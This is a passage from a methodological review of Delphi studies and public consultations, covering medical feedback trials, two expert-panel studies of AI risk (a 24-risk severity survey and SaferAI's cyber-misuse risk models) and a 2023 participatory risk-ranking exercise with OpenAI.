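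It is unclear whether patients or professionals defer more to the other group. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, collected 2,298 reasons that participants in three cancer surveys gave for changing a score. The most common was having time to reflect. The second most common was trying to see the outcome from someone else's point of view, which professionals mentioned more often than patients did in every survey. Participants cited the influence of patients' scores 103 times and of professionals' scores 14 times. This suggests that professionals defer to patients, but in the largest survey only 29% of the eligible participants gave any reason, and professionals may be more willing to report listening to patients than ignoring them.

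### Where patients and clinicians already agreed

In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 79 outcomes of treatment for localised prostate cancer. They added a third arm, whose members saw the scores of patients and professionals merged into one distribution. The second round had 109 patients and 49 professionals.

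Feedback made no meaningful difference to how often patients and professionals agreed. They agreed on 92% of the outcomes with peer-only feedback, 90% with separate feedback from both groups and 87% with merged feedback. In the first round, before anyone had seen feedback, the figures for the same three arms were 91%, 90% and 84%.

| Survey | Agreement in round 1 | Round 2, peer-only | Round 2, both groups shown separately |
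|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Oesophageal | 67% | 65% | 78% |
| Breast | 91% | 82% | 94% |
| Prostate | 90–91% | 92% | 90% |

Brookes and colleagues used a looser rule for retaining items in the first round, so a second figure lower than the first does not necessarily mean that agreement fell in their surveys.

The trials suggest that the choice of feedback matters most when the groups initially disagree strongly. People who learn that the other group agrees with them have little reason to change their answers. The breast survey fits this explanation less well, because feedback made a difference of 12 percentage points despite high initial agreement, but that amounts to only four of the survey's 34 items. The prostate trial was also small, with about 16 professionals in each arm, and MacLennan and colleagues do not rule out a modest effect.

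Organisers can check after the first round whether their groups disagree. If they do, the choice of feedback can affect the result, and merged feedback can hide a smaller group's view. For example, if 90 engineers give a hazard an average rating of 4 and 10 patients give it an average of 8, the merged average is 4.4. Panel members could not tell from that number alone that the patients were alarmed.

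### Experiments with panel membership

An older trial comes closest to randomising the make-up of the panel. In *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings* (Campbell, 1999), British family physicians and health care managers rated 240 possible indicators of the quality of primary care. After the first round, equal numbers from each profession received feedback from either their own profession or the whole sample, which created two single-profession panels and two mixed ones. Managers rated the indicators significantly higher than physicians did, and participants who saw the whole sample's answers changed their ratings under the other profession's influence.

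*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that RAND convened in 1990 and 1991 to judge when spinal manipulation is appropriate for low back pain. One panel mixed physicians and chiropractors, and the other consisted only of chiropractors. *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992) reports that the all-chiropractor panel rated 1,570 clinical situations. Both panels judged manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more likely to approve it. The panellists were not assigned at random, and with only one panel of each kind, a persuasive individual could have produced part of the difference.

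However, a later paper, *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006), supports the general pattern. It examined 22 comparisons of individuals within groups and 30 comparisons between groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who do not, and people whose work is subject to a performance criterion are more critical of it. Specialty was the only participant characteristic for which the review found general evidence of an effect.

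In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007), 346 English clinicians in 20 groups rated mental health treatments for three conditions, including chronic fatigue syndrome. Some groups consisted only of general practitioners, and others also included mental health professionals. On a nine-point scale, general practitioners rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did. Seeing the group's answers closed only part of such gaps, as participants lowered their second rating by about 0.3 points for each point by which their first had exceeded the group's median. A panel's result therefore depended more on whom the organisers recruited than on the answers members saw afterwards.

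Random allocation does not correct for who volunteers. Only about 6% to 7% of the general practitioners whom Carpenter and colleagues invited took part in the first round, compared with about 16% of the mental health professionals. If clinicians with strong opinions were more likely to accept, every group in the study would overrepresent them.

A mixed panel is not necessarily closer to the truth. In the sixteen groups of the English research programme that met in person, the final ratings matched the published research in only 51% of 192 scenarios, and the groups of general practitioners matched it more often than the mixed groups did. One reason may be that some of the mental health professionals were rating treatments they provided themselves. Hutchings and Raine recommend groups from several specialties because they can consider a wider range of opinions. Variety also helps to cancel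 errors when ratings are averaged, but it can bring in a group with a stake in the answer.

### Delphi against other ways of running a group

The trials of patients and clinicians cannot show which type of feedback gives more accurate answers because, as Brookes and colleagues point out, a core outcome set has no correct version. To measure accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they can check.

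Rowe and Wright counted twelve accuracy studies in favour of Delphi over a plain average, but the support is less impressive when the studies are examined individually. Only five found significant increases in accuracy from round to round, and two of those may have analysed the same data. The other seven gave qualified support. In one, for example, Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. In one of the two studies that went against Delphi, the panels ended up less accurate than their first-round averages on seven of eight questions.

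Delphi has performed much less well against the nominal group technique than against ordinary meetings. Two studies favoured nominal groups, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. Most of Delphi's advantage over ordinary meetings may therefore come from private answers and a fixed structure, which both methods share.

Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2006), in *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines*, compared Delphi and nominal groups with 213 clinicians from the same English programme. Neither method's ratings were clearly closer to the research evidence. The Delphi groups were more reliable, with kappa coefficients (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.88 and 0.89, against 0.41 and 0.65 for the nominal groups. But the Delphi groups had about 42 members each and the nominal groups about 11, judging by the numbers in Carpenter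 and colleagues. A median of 42 answers varies less than a median of 11, so group size may explain much of the difference in reliability.

The content of feedback also seems to affect accuracy. Rowe and Wright compared panellists who received averages, those who received other people's reasons and those who simply answered again. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least readily, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer, and their accuracy improved most. In another randomised trial, described by Brookes and colleagues, participants who saw only reasons ended up agreeing less than those who also saw summary statistics. An organiser who judges a Delphi study by how far the answers converged may therefore choose feedback that improves accuracy less.

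### What carries over to AI risk

A search of one large preprint archive found no experiment since 2025 that randomised the make-up of an AI risk panel or the feedback its members saw. Many panels are too small to divide. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), only seven experts completed every task, and the organisers discarded data from two who had misread the question. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating a panel with language models and repeating the elicitation with one feature changed, as *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes. This shows how the models respond to the change, but people might respond differently.

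The effect of thresholds also applies to AI risk studies, because it is arithmetic. In any study that sorts risks into those above and below a line, small shifts in opinion can change the list. Saeri and colleagues use a 10% chance of catastrophe as a reference level, and they warn that small changes to the wording of their severity scale could move individual risks across that level.

The effect of profession probably carries over to AI panels too, although nobody has tested this with a randomised one. By analogy with the clinicians, AI developers might rate the use of AI systems as more appropriate than others do, and rate rules that bind developers as less useful. A panel of developers could lean that way even if every member answered honestly.

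The benefit of showing each group the other's answers depends on the task. If a panel is deciding which harms are intolerable, agreement between patients and engineers has some value in itself, provided that neither group has simply given up. If the panel is estimating a probability, agreement is valuable only if it brings the estimate closer to the truth, and none of the trials of patients and clinicians measured whether it did. Feedback can even make the estimate less accurate. Affected people improve an average partly because their errors differ from those of specialists, and they may lose that independence once they see the specialists' numbers. The patients in the medical surveys had also undergone the treatment in question, whereas many AI panels judge harms that none of their members have experienced.

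An AI risk study could test this with little extra work. Brookes and colleagues needed little more than a random allocation list and a mail merge. Saeri and colleagues had a panel of 272 experts, and half of a panel that size would match the biggest arms in the trials by Brookes and colleagues. Organisers could recruit specialists and affected people, show a random half of them only their own group's answers, and show the rest both groups' answers with reasons. If some questions concerned events within the next year, the organisers could later compare the two halves on accuracy as well as agreement.

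## Delphi studies of AI risk with expert panels

Two recent Delphi studies of AI risk were designed very differently. Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, asked nine experts to estimate the separate parts of one kind of cyberattack. Neither team randomised its panel or its feedback, so readers have to judge the panels' influence from who took part and what they were asked.

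### Three rounds on 24 risks

The 24 risks come from a catalogue that MIT researchers compiled from 74 earlier lists. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The team ran the survey online from September to November 2025 and asked about harm over the next five years.

Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, a government AI agency or a think tank, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. To recruit them, the team invited people from a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public self-nomination form, and approached professional networks. The panellists came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 (79%) completed all three rounds.

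Panellists rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts.

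Spreading points over the levels reveals differences that a single rating would hide, as two invented panellists show.

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Panellist B | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 3.0 |

A and B both give a mean severity of 3, but A gives a catastrophe no chance and B gives it a 30% chance. Saeri and colleagues therefore report the mean severity and the chance of catastrophe separately.

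The panellists also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, and how responsible each actor is for dealing with it. Finally, every panellist, whatever their field, chose up to three of the 24 risks as the ones that worried them most.

Between rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of the comments written by a language model. This was better feedback than many Delphi panels receive, since seeing other people's reasons seems to improve accuracy more than seeing averages does. Some panellists changed their minds because of it. After reading the others' comments, one raised their rating of schools' and universities' vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from minimal to high. Another rated every actor as highly vulnerable to false information and kept that rating, while acknowledging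 that it might not be the consensus.

The team has made its data public, but the paper gives no first-round results and no measure of how far answers moved between rounds, so readers cannot tell how much of the final agreement existed before anyone saw feedback. The published comments don't show this either, because the team selected them for clarity and variety. The organisers also filled in each person's previous answers on the later questionnaires. This saved time but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so stable answers are weak evidence of firm opinions.

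### How likely the panel thought a catastrophe was

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Panellists with expertise | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
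| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. It overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from what an AI system can do, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both.

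The order within the top five means little, because only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the first from the fifth. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more. Under business as usual, the panel put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Some of those 18 estimates are close to 10%, and the interval for false information extends below it.

To calculate the intervals, the team repeatedly drew new samples from its panellists and recorded how much the average varied. The intervals therefore measure how much the result depends on which panellists answered, but cannot show whether the panel as a whole was too worried or too calm.

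The percentages are averages, and Saeri and colleagues report that panellists disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel that is moderately worried throughout or from one that is deeply divided. For example, if eight of ten panellists say 5% and the other two say 80%, the mean is 20% but the median is 5%.

The panel did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and readers cannot find it by adding up the 18 risks. If each had a chance of exactly 10% and all were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same event would count as a catastrophe under all 18 headings, it would be only 10%. The team expects the risks to be correlated.

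With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The largest drops were among the risks that had started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that these risks may be easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that they may have had further to fall. The last reason cannot be the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics started lower than weapons and cyberattacks but fell slightly further, by 10 percentage points compared with 9. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics more than halved, while that from weapons and cyberattacks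 fell by about 43%. The panel apparently thought that modest efforts could considerably ease the race between developers. One panellist suggested that developers could set up a jointly owned insurer and police each other through it.

The comparison between the scenarios is still rough. The team described the mitigations briefly, because naming a budget might have anchored panellists on a number, and it accepts that they may have imagined quite different policies. One panellist noticed that their own estimates had shifted by about five percentage points between the scenarios and wondered how much of this round-number shift was cognitive bias.

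### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel considered AI users and "affected stakeholders" the most vulnerable. Affected stakeholders include consumers and employees who are subject to an AI system's decisions without using it, such as patients whom a hospital's triage software sorts. Both groups had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data had a median of 2 for most risks.

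Responsibility ratings were very different. For most risks, medians were 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies), but 2 or 3 for affected stakeholders. Saeri and colleagues point out that this gap is normal in risk governance. For example, passengers are the most vulnerable to plane crashes, but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent them. But aviation has binding standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act, and the team considers such arrangements for AI new or absent.

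The panel rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI, all of which could matter for triage software.

The paper describes the consensus threshold for these ratings inconsistently. The methods section requires at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. A supplement gives the second figure as 50%, and the chart captions mention only the first condition. If 92% of answers lay within one point of the median and 55% matched it, the result would count as consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the one in the methods section.

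The panel agreed most often on vulnerability ratings at the top of the scale. It reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this difference may come from the consensus rule, which requires more than half the panel to choose the median. Since 5 is the highest possible answer, a median of 5 already means that at least half the panel chose it, so the rule is almost automatically satisfied. By comparison, the median can be 3 even if only a third of the panel chose 3.

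Some panellists objected to how the question treated responsibility. One compared regulators to judges, who are responsible for dealing with crime but not in the sense that criminals are responsible for it. Another argued that holding toolmakers responsible for every misuse would only produce blunt knives. The questionnaire defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. A regulator may have a strong duty to act but have done little to cause the harm, and a single rating cannot show that difference. Saeri and colleagues list this as a limitation and describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not resolve it.

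The team's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributes three policy implications to the experts: stronger controls, enforceable rules, and international coordination with structural reform. The team inferred these from the experts' ratings, though many panellists may well support all three. The questionnaire asked how severe the risks were and who should deal with them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work.

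### How the panel's make-up may have shaped the results

The entry criteria favoured people who work on AI risk, which helped because rating 24 technical risks requires knowledge that most people lack. But people who think the risks are serious are more likely to choose such work. The team concedes that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

Suppose, for example, that half of all AI experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 25% and half put it at 5%, so the average among all experts is 15%. If the more worried half are twice as likely to join a panel, the panel's average will be about 18%, however large the panel is.

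The team could measure the response rate for only two of its recruitment channels, the database and nominations by colleagues. It invited 826 people through these channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The public form and professional networks supplied the rest of the panel, between a quarter and two fifths of it, depending on whether "completed" refers to one round or all three. The paper does not compare these volunteers with the people the team invited, so readers cannot tell whether self-nomination raised the estimates.

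Panellists also judged for themselves which risks they had expertise in, claiming eight or nine of the 24 on average. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In Dalkey's experiments, such self-ratings predicted a person's accuracy poorly.

Ratings by field also make the risks harder to rank, because a different group judged each one. Environmental harm is among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. It may be hard to reduce, or the 34 people who rated it may have been more pessimistic than the 163 who rated lack of transparency. The panels overlap, so the team could tell these explanations apart by comparing the same person's ratings of different risks.

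The question about top concerns is a partial check on the severity ranking, since all panellists could choose from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of the panel, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 24%. The top five also included dangerous capabilities, but not competitive dynamics or false information. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity. Some of these differences may arise because people worry about a risk for reasons that the severity scale leaves out.

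Of the 211 panellists with a recorded region, 79% were from North America or Europe and only five were from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. One panellist wrote that the concentration of AI resources in the global north makes the global south extremely vulnerable, a claim that few people on the panel could have judged from experience.

More than two thirds of the 227 panellists whose employer type is known worked for universities or other research organisations. Nine worked for leading AI companies and twelve for governments. The panel placed most of the responsibility on groups that had few members on it, and a panel of developers might have divided the responsibility differently. No one joined as a representative of affected people, so the finding that the public is highly vulnerable reflects specialists' judgement about other people.

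### What counted as a catastrophe

The team needed one scale to compare 24 risks with very different harms, so it adapted existing scales to cover ten types of harm. Three of the ten appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
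| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than a million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

The lower levels of the severity scale suit a single incident better than five years of harm across the world. One panellist said that a lawyer who files a court document with AI-invented citations could cause a $10,000 loss in a single case. A risk that cost the world $2 million over five years would count as "substantial". A mean severity near 3.5 is less alarming than it sounds because hardly any widespread risk could score close to 1.

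Another panellist asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which no level at the upper end of the scale covers. The gap arose from a trial of the questionnaire, in which six experts found the original $10 billion threshold for a catastrophe too low because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion and decided against adding a sixth level, which would have made the questionnaire harder to answer.

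The higher threshold did not solve the problem for everyone. Several comments refer to a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. One panellist who read the scale this way wrote that AI-assisted financial scams had already passed that level. A panellist who pictured a single disaster would have given a much lower probability for the same state of the world. The published scale has no rule about adding up losses.

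Panellists also asked what they should compare the harm with. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be catastrophic on this scale, even if society as a whole became richer. Another gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the realistic alternative is a blood test that those patients' insurance would not cover, it is hard to say how much harm the formula does.

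A reader raised a similar question under a web forum post about the results by Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a member of the team. The reader asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of these risks instead of AI alone. If they would barely change, the panel might be attributing to AI a danger that existed anyway. The study cannot rule this out because the panel was not asked for the same probabilities without AI.

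The scale also puts very different harms at the same level. A million deaths ranks with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, and election interference ranks with a loss of $10,000. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than with one million. They recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer, did not fit any of the ten types of harm, because none applied to AI systems. The team instructed panellists to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. The team left AI welfare out of the charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. But the statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes it.

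These problems affect comparisons between risks more than the general finding that the panel was worried. An 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment may refer mostly to lost wages, while a 12% chance from weapons and cyberattacks may refer mostly to mass deaths. A government would have good reason to treat these two risks differently, even though the figures are almost the same.

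### SaferAI's pilot study

SaferAI asks experts about the steps that lead to harm rather than the likelihood of a catastrophe. Its first attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, covered the creation of malware, one step in a cyberattack on a large company. The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance that criminals would succeed without AI. They then saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles for testing AI models. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve each task. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest one their AI could solve.

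The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI models available in early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. They disagreed widely, and the design gave them little time to find out why. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to study it and answer, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. SaferAI made the next study much more demanding.

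| | Pilot (March 2025) | Main study (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts invited | 20 | 43 |
| Experts who took part | 9, of whom 7 finished | 9 |
| Quantities to estimate | 1 | 10 |
| Sets of AI test tasks | 1 | 2 |
| Time | One two-hour workshop | Weeks or months, with one workshop |

### Splitting a cyberattack into factors

The main study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, contains nine risk models, each for a different type of attack. The nine human experts worked on only one of them, in which criminals extort money from small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI used language models to simulate experts for the other eight.

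Each model calculates the expected damage per year as

number of criminal groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack.

Invented figures show how small changes in the factors multiply.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | × 1.25 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | × 1.4 |
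| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$50 million** | **$126 million** | **× 2.52** |

The damage rises by more than 150%, even though no factor rises by more than 40%. An expert who guessed the total directly might easily miss this.

The model assumes that an attacker has to complete every step to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the previous one. With four steps at 50% each, the attack succeeds 6.25% of the time. If AI raises the chance of completing each step to 60%, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time, roughly twice as often.

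SaferAI took the figures for a world without AI from incident data, case studies and reports by security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. The experts then estimated how each factor would change as AI models became more capable. As in the pilot, test tasks of increasing difficulty represented the levels of capability. The tasks came from Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which uses real software flaws.

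Each expert made fifty sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After the first round, the experts met online to discuss their answers and reasons. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, led the discussion, which was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence rather than reach agreement. The experts then gave their final estimates alone. They lost some of the protection that anonymous rounds offer, but they could question each other directly about technical details.

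### Why the experts agreed less about quantities

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. As the test tasks became harder, the variation grew for quantities but stayed about the same for probabilities.

The difference in variation is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a step succeeds 40% of the time without AI, AI cannot make it succeed more than two and a half times as often, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The number of criminal groups has no such upper limit, so one expert might expect it to double and another might expect it to grow twentyfold. SaferAI notes that this alone could explain the difference. Another likely reason is that test tasks measure technical skill, which relates fairly directly to whether an attack works but much less directly to how many people will take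 up crime.

Some answers suggest that estimating was difficult. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as if the AI's ability made no difference.

SaferAI also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group were less sure of themselves. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. An expert who treats disagreement as a reason for doubt would have a high correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the average, and others hardly did. The correlations don't measure the experts' accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

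### Combining the estimates by simulation

To combine the estimates, SaferAI turned each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. It then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. The resulting distribution of expected damage reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

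Taking all the factors from the same expert in each draw affects the estimated damage. Suppose one expert thinks that AI will double all four factors and another thinks it will change none of them. The first expects 2⁴ = 16 times the damage and the second expects no increase, so the average is 8.5 times. If the computer chose an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 1.5⁴, or about 5 times. That would understate the risk by mixing the views of two people who each have a consistent picture.

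With only nine experts, one person can strongly affect the average. If eight expected the damage to double and the ninth expected it to increase fiftyfold, the average would be about a sevenfold increase, which none of them expected. Something similar may have happened in the study. The average of the simulated results was higher than at least three-quarters of them, because a minority of very high values pulled it up.

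### Why SaferAI advises against using the numbers yet

SaferAI recommends against basing decisions on its exact figures at this stage. Much of the information its risk model needs is secret or does not exist. Criminals do not publish their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputation. The most important link in the calculation, from an AI model's test results to the success of real attacks, is also a matter of opinion.

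The model leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction. It assumes that criminals have full access to an AI system's abilities, although safeguards might stop some of them. It does not include defenders who use AI to protect themselves. In the model, each step either succeeds or fails, whereas a real attacker may succeed partly and leave traces that cause trouble later. Rare but enormous losses may account for much of the expected damage, and they are particularly hard to estimate.

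The panel is another reason for caution. SaferAI calls its nine experts a convenience sample, meaning it took those who were willing, and about four in five of the people it approached declined or did not respond. The two studies also share an author, Malcolm Murray, who is first author of both SaferAI papers and co-wrote the paper by Saeri and colleagues.

SaferAI still considers the models useful for setting priorities and showing where experts disagree. A critic who thinks the number of criminal groups will not grow can change that figure and recalculate the damage. Critics cannot recalculate the 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks in this way, because the panellists estimated the probability of the outcome but not the steps leading to it.

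The trade-off for this transparency is a narrow scope. Nine experts spent weeks or months on one type of attack by one type of criminal, while the larger panel covered 24 risks in three questionnaires. Splitting a risk into factors also works best when the harm follows a known sequence of steps, as an attack on a company does. It would be much harder for power centralisation or the loss of a shared sense of reality, where experts do not agree on what the steps would be.

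## Public consultations and participatory audits of AI risk

The two Delphi panels assessed harms that would mostly fall on people outside the panels. Organisers of public consultations and participatory audits ask such people to rank their concerns or to look for harms in a particular system.

### The 2023 consultation with OpenAI

An early attempt to have the public rank AI risks took place in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT launched. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans took part over two weeks, and the sample matched national statistics on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would consider the results and respond to them.

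Participants in a wiki survey compared pairs of endings for a sentence about making AI safe, which began "I want to make sure". The organisers wrote 92 endings and accepted another 44 from participants, which made 136 statements and 9,180 possible pairs.

Each statement's score depended on its ratio of wins to losses. The published scores look like percentages, so a statement that won two votes for every one it lost would score about 67. Every vote produces one win and one loss, so the average score is 50 if all statements appear equally often. The scores compare the statements in the survey with each other and don't measure how many Americans agree with them.

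| Rank | Statement (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI and do not rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | AI has controls for facts, hate speech, violence and harmful questions | 64 |
| 4 | People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works | 63 |
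| … | | |
| 134 | AI models face the same regulation as nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI models can say what they like, as people can | 33 |
| 136 | AI runs wild without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

Overreliance, which the 272 experts polled by Saeri and colleagues ranked twentieth by severity, appeared in the winning statement. But the statement also included a call for public understanding of AI, and voters could not choose one part without the other.

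Participants wrote about a third of the statements but all of the top five. If it made no difference who wrote a statement, this would happen in about one in 330 surveys. Perhaps the organisers had overlooked what mattered most to people. Participants may also have written broader statements, which are easier to like. The third-ranked statement combines several safeguards, and hardly anyone objects to AI that helps people. The organisers wrote theirs to match specific things a test could measure, such as whether a language model pretends to be human.

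### How a second choice can win

The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Misuse came fourth, ahead of every other specific risk. The organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any particular risk.

Pairwise voting can produce this result even if governance is nobody's main concern. Suppose three voters rank four statements as follows.

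| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Scams | Oversight | Jobs | Bias |
| Voter B | Jobs | Oversight | Bias | Scams |
| Voter C | Bias | Oversight | Scams | Jobs |

If each voter sees every pair once, oversight wins six of its nine votes and scores 67. Each of the three risks wins four of nine and scores 44. Oversight comes first because it is every voter's second choice and they disagree about which risk is worst. The scores would therefore be a poor guide to what the voters fear most, but oversight may still be a sensible place for a company to start, since it could help with all three fears.

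Low scores are even harder to interpret. "Let it run wild" probably came last because people rejected it. The statement that people should not become too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners was also among the five lowest, with a score of 37. Few voters can have wanted such attachment, so they probably considered other things more important. A third low-scoring statement concerned models that repeat whatever the user will agree with. Its published wording lacks a "not", so it reads as a request for flattery. If voters saw it in that form, its score, also 37, may mean that they disliked flattery, and the organisers would be wrong to treat preventing flattery as a low priority.

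### The statements that voters never saw

The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, irrelevant comments and statements they "could not action on", all categories they had chosen in advance. Their example of the last category is "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

Removing one such statement hardly changes the scores of the others. Each statement was compared with 135 others, so if the top-scoring statement had lost every vote against one additional statement, its score would have fallen from 67 to about 66.5. But the removed statement has no score, so nobody can tell how often people would have preferred stopping AI altogether to, say, better fact-checking.

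Voters did see the opposite extreme, a demand to let AI run wild, although OpenAI could not have abolished regulation any more than it could have abolished AI. The organisers cited the demand's last place as evidence that Americans "categorically reject" a Wild West. The results therefore support the claim that people want rules for AI, but they can't show whether people want AI at all, even with rules.

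Total opposition might also have done badly. The demand to regulate AI like nuclear weapons stayed in the vote and came third from last, and the question was how to make AI safe, which suits people who expect it to continue. The organisers also had a practical reason to leave out demands that no company would meet, because they wanted results that a company could use. But their report makes recommendations to governments too, and governments can restrict or ban a technology. It would have been better to keep the statement in the vote and mark it as one that OpenAI was unlikely to act on.

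### What OpenAI did with the results

After the vote, six participants met OpenAI at a roundtable. The organisers had contacted the first few people who volunteered and interviewed them briefly to check that they were serious, so the six were not a random sample of the 1,000. One feared that AI would weaken independent thinking, just as satellite navigation had stopped people from memorising routes. Another learned at the meeting that he could not teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it, because chatbots do not generally change through individual conversations.

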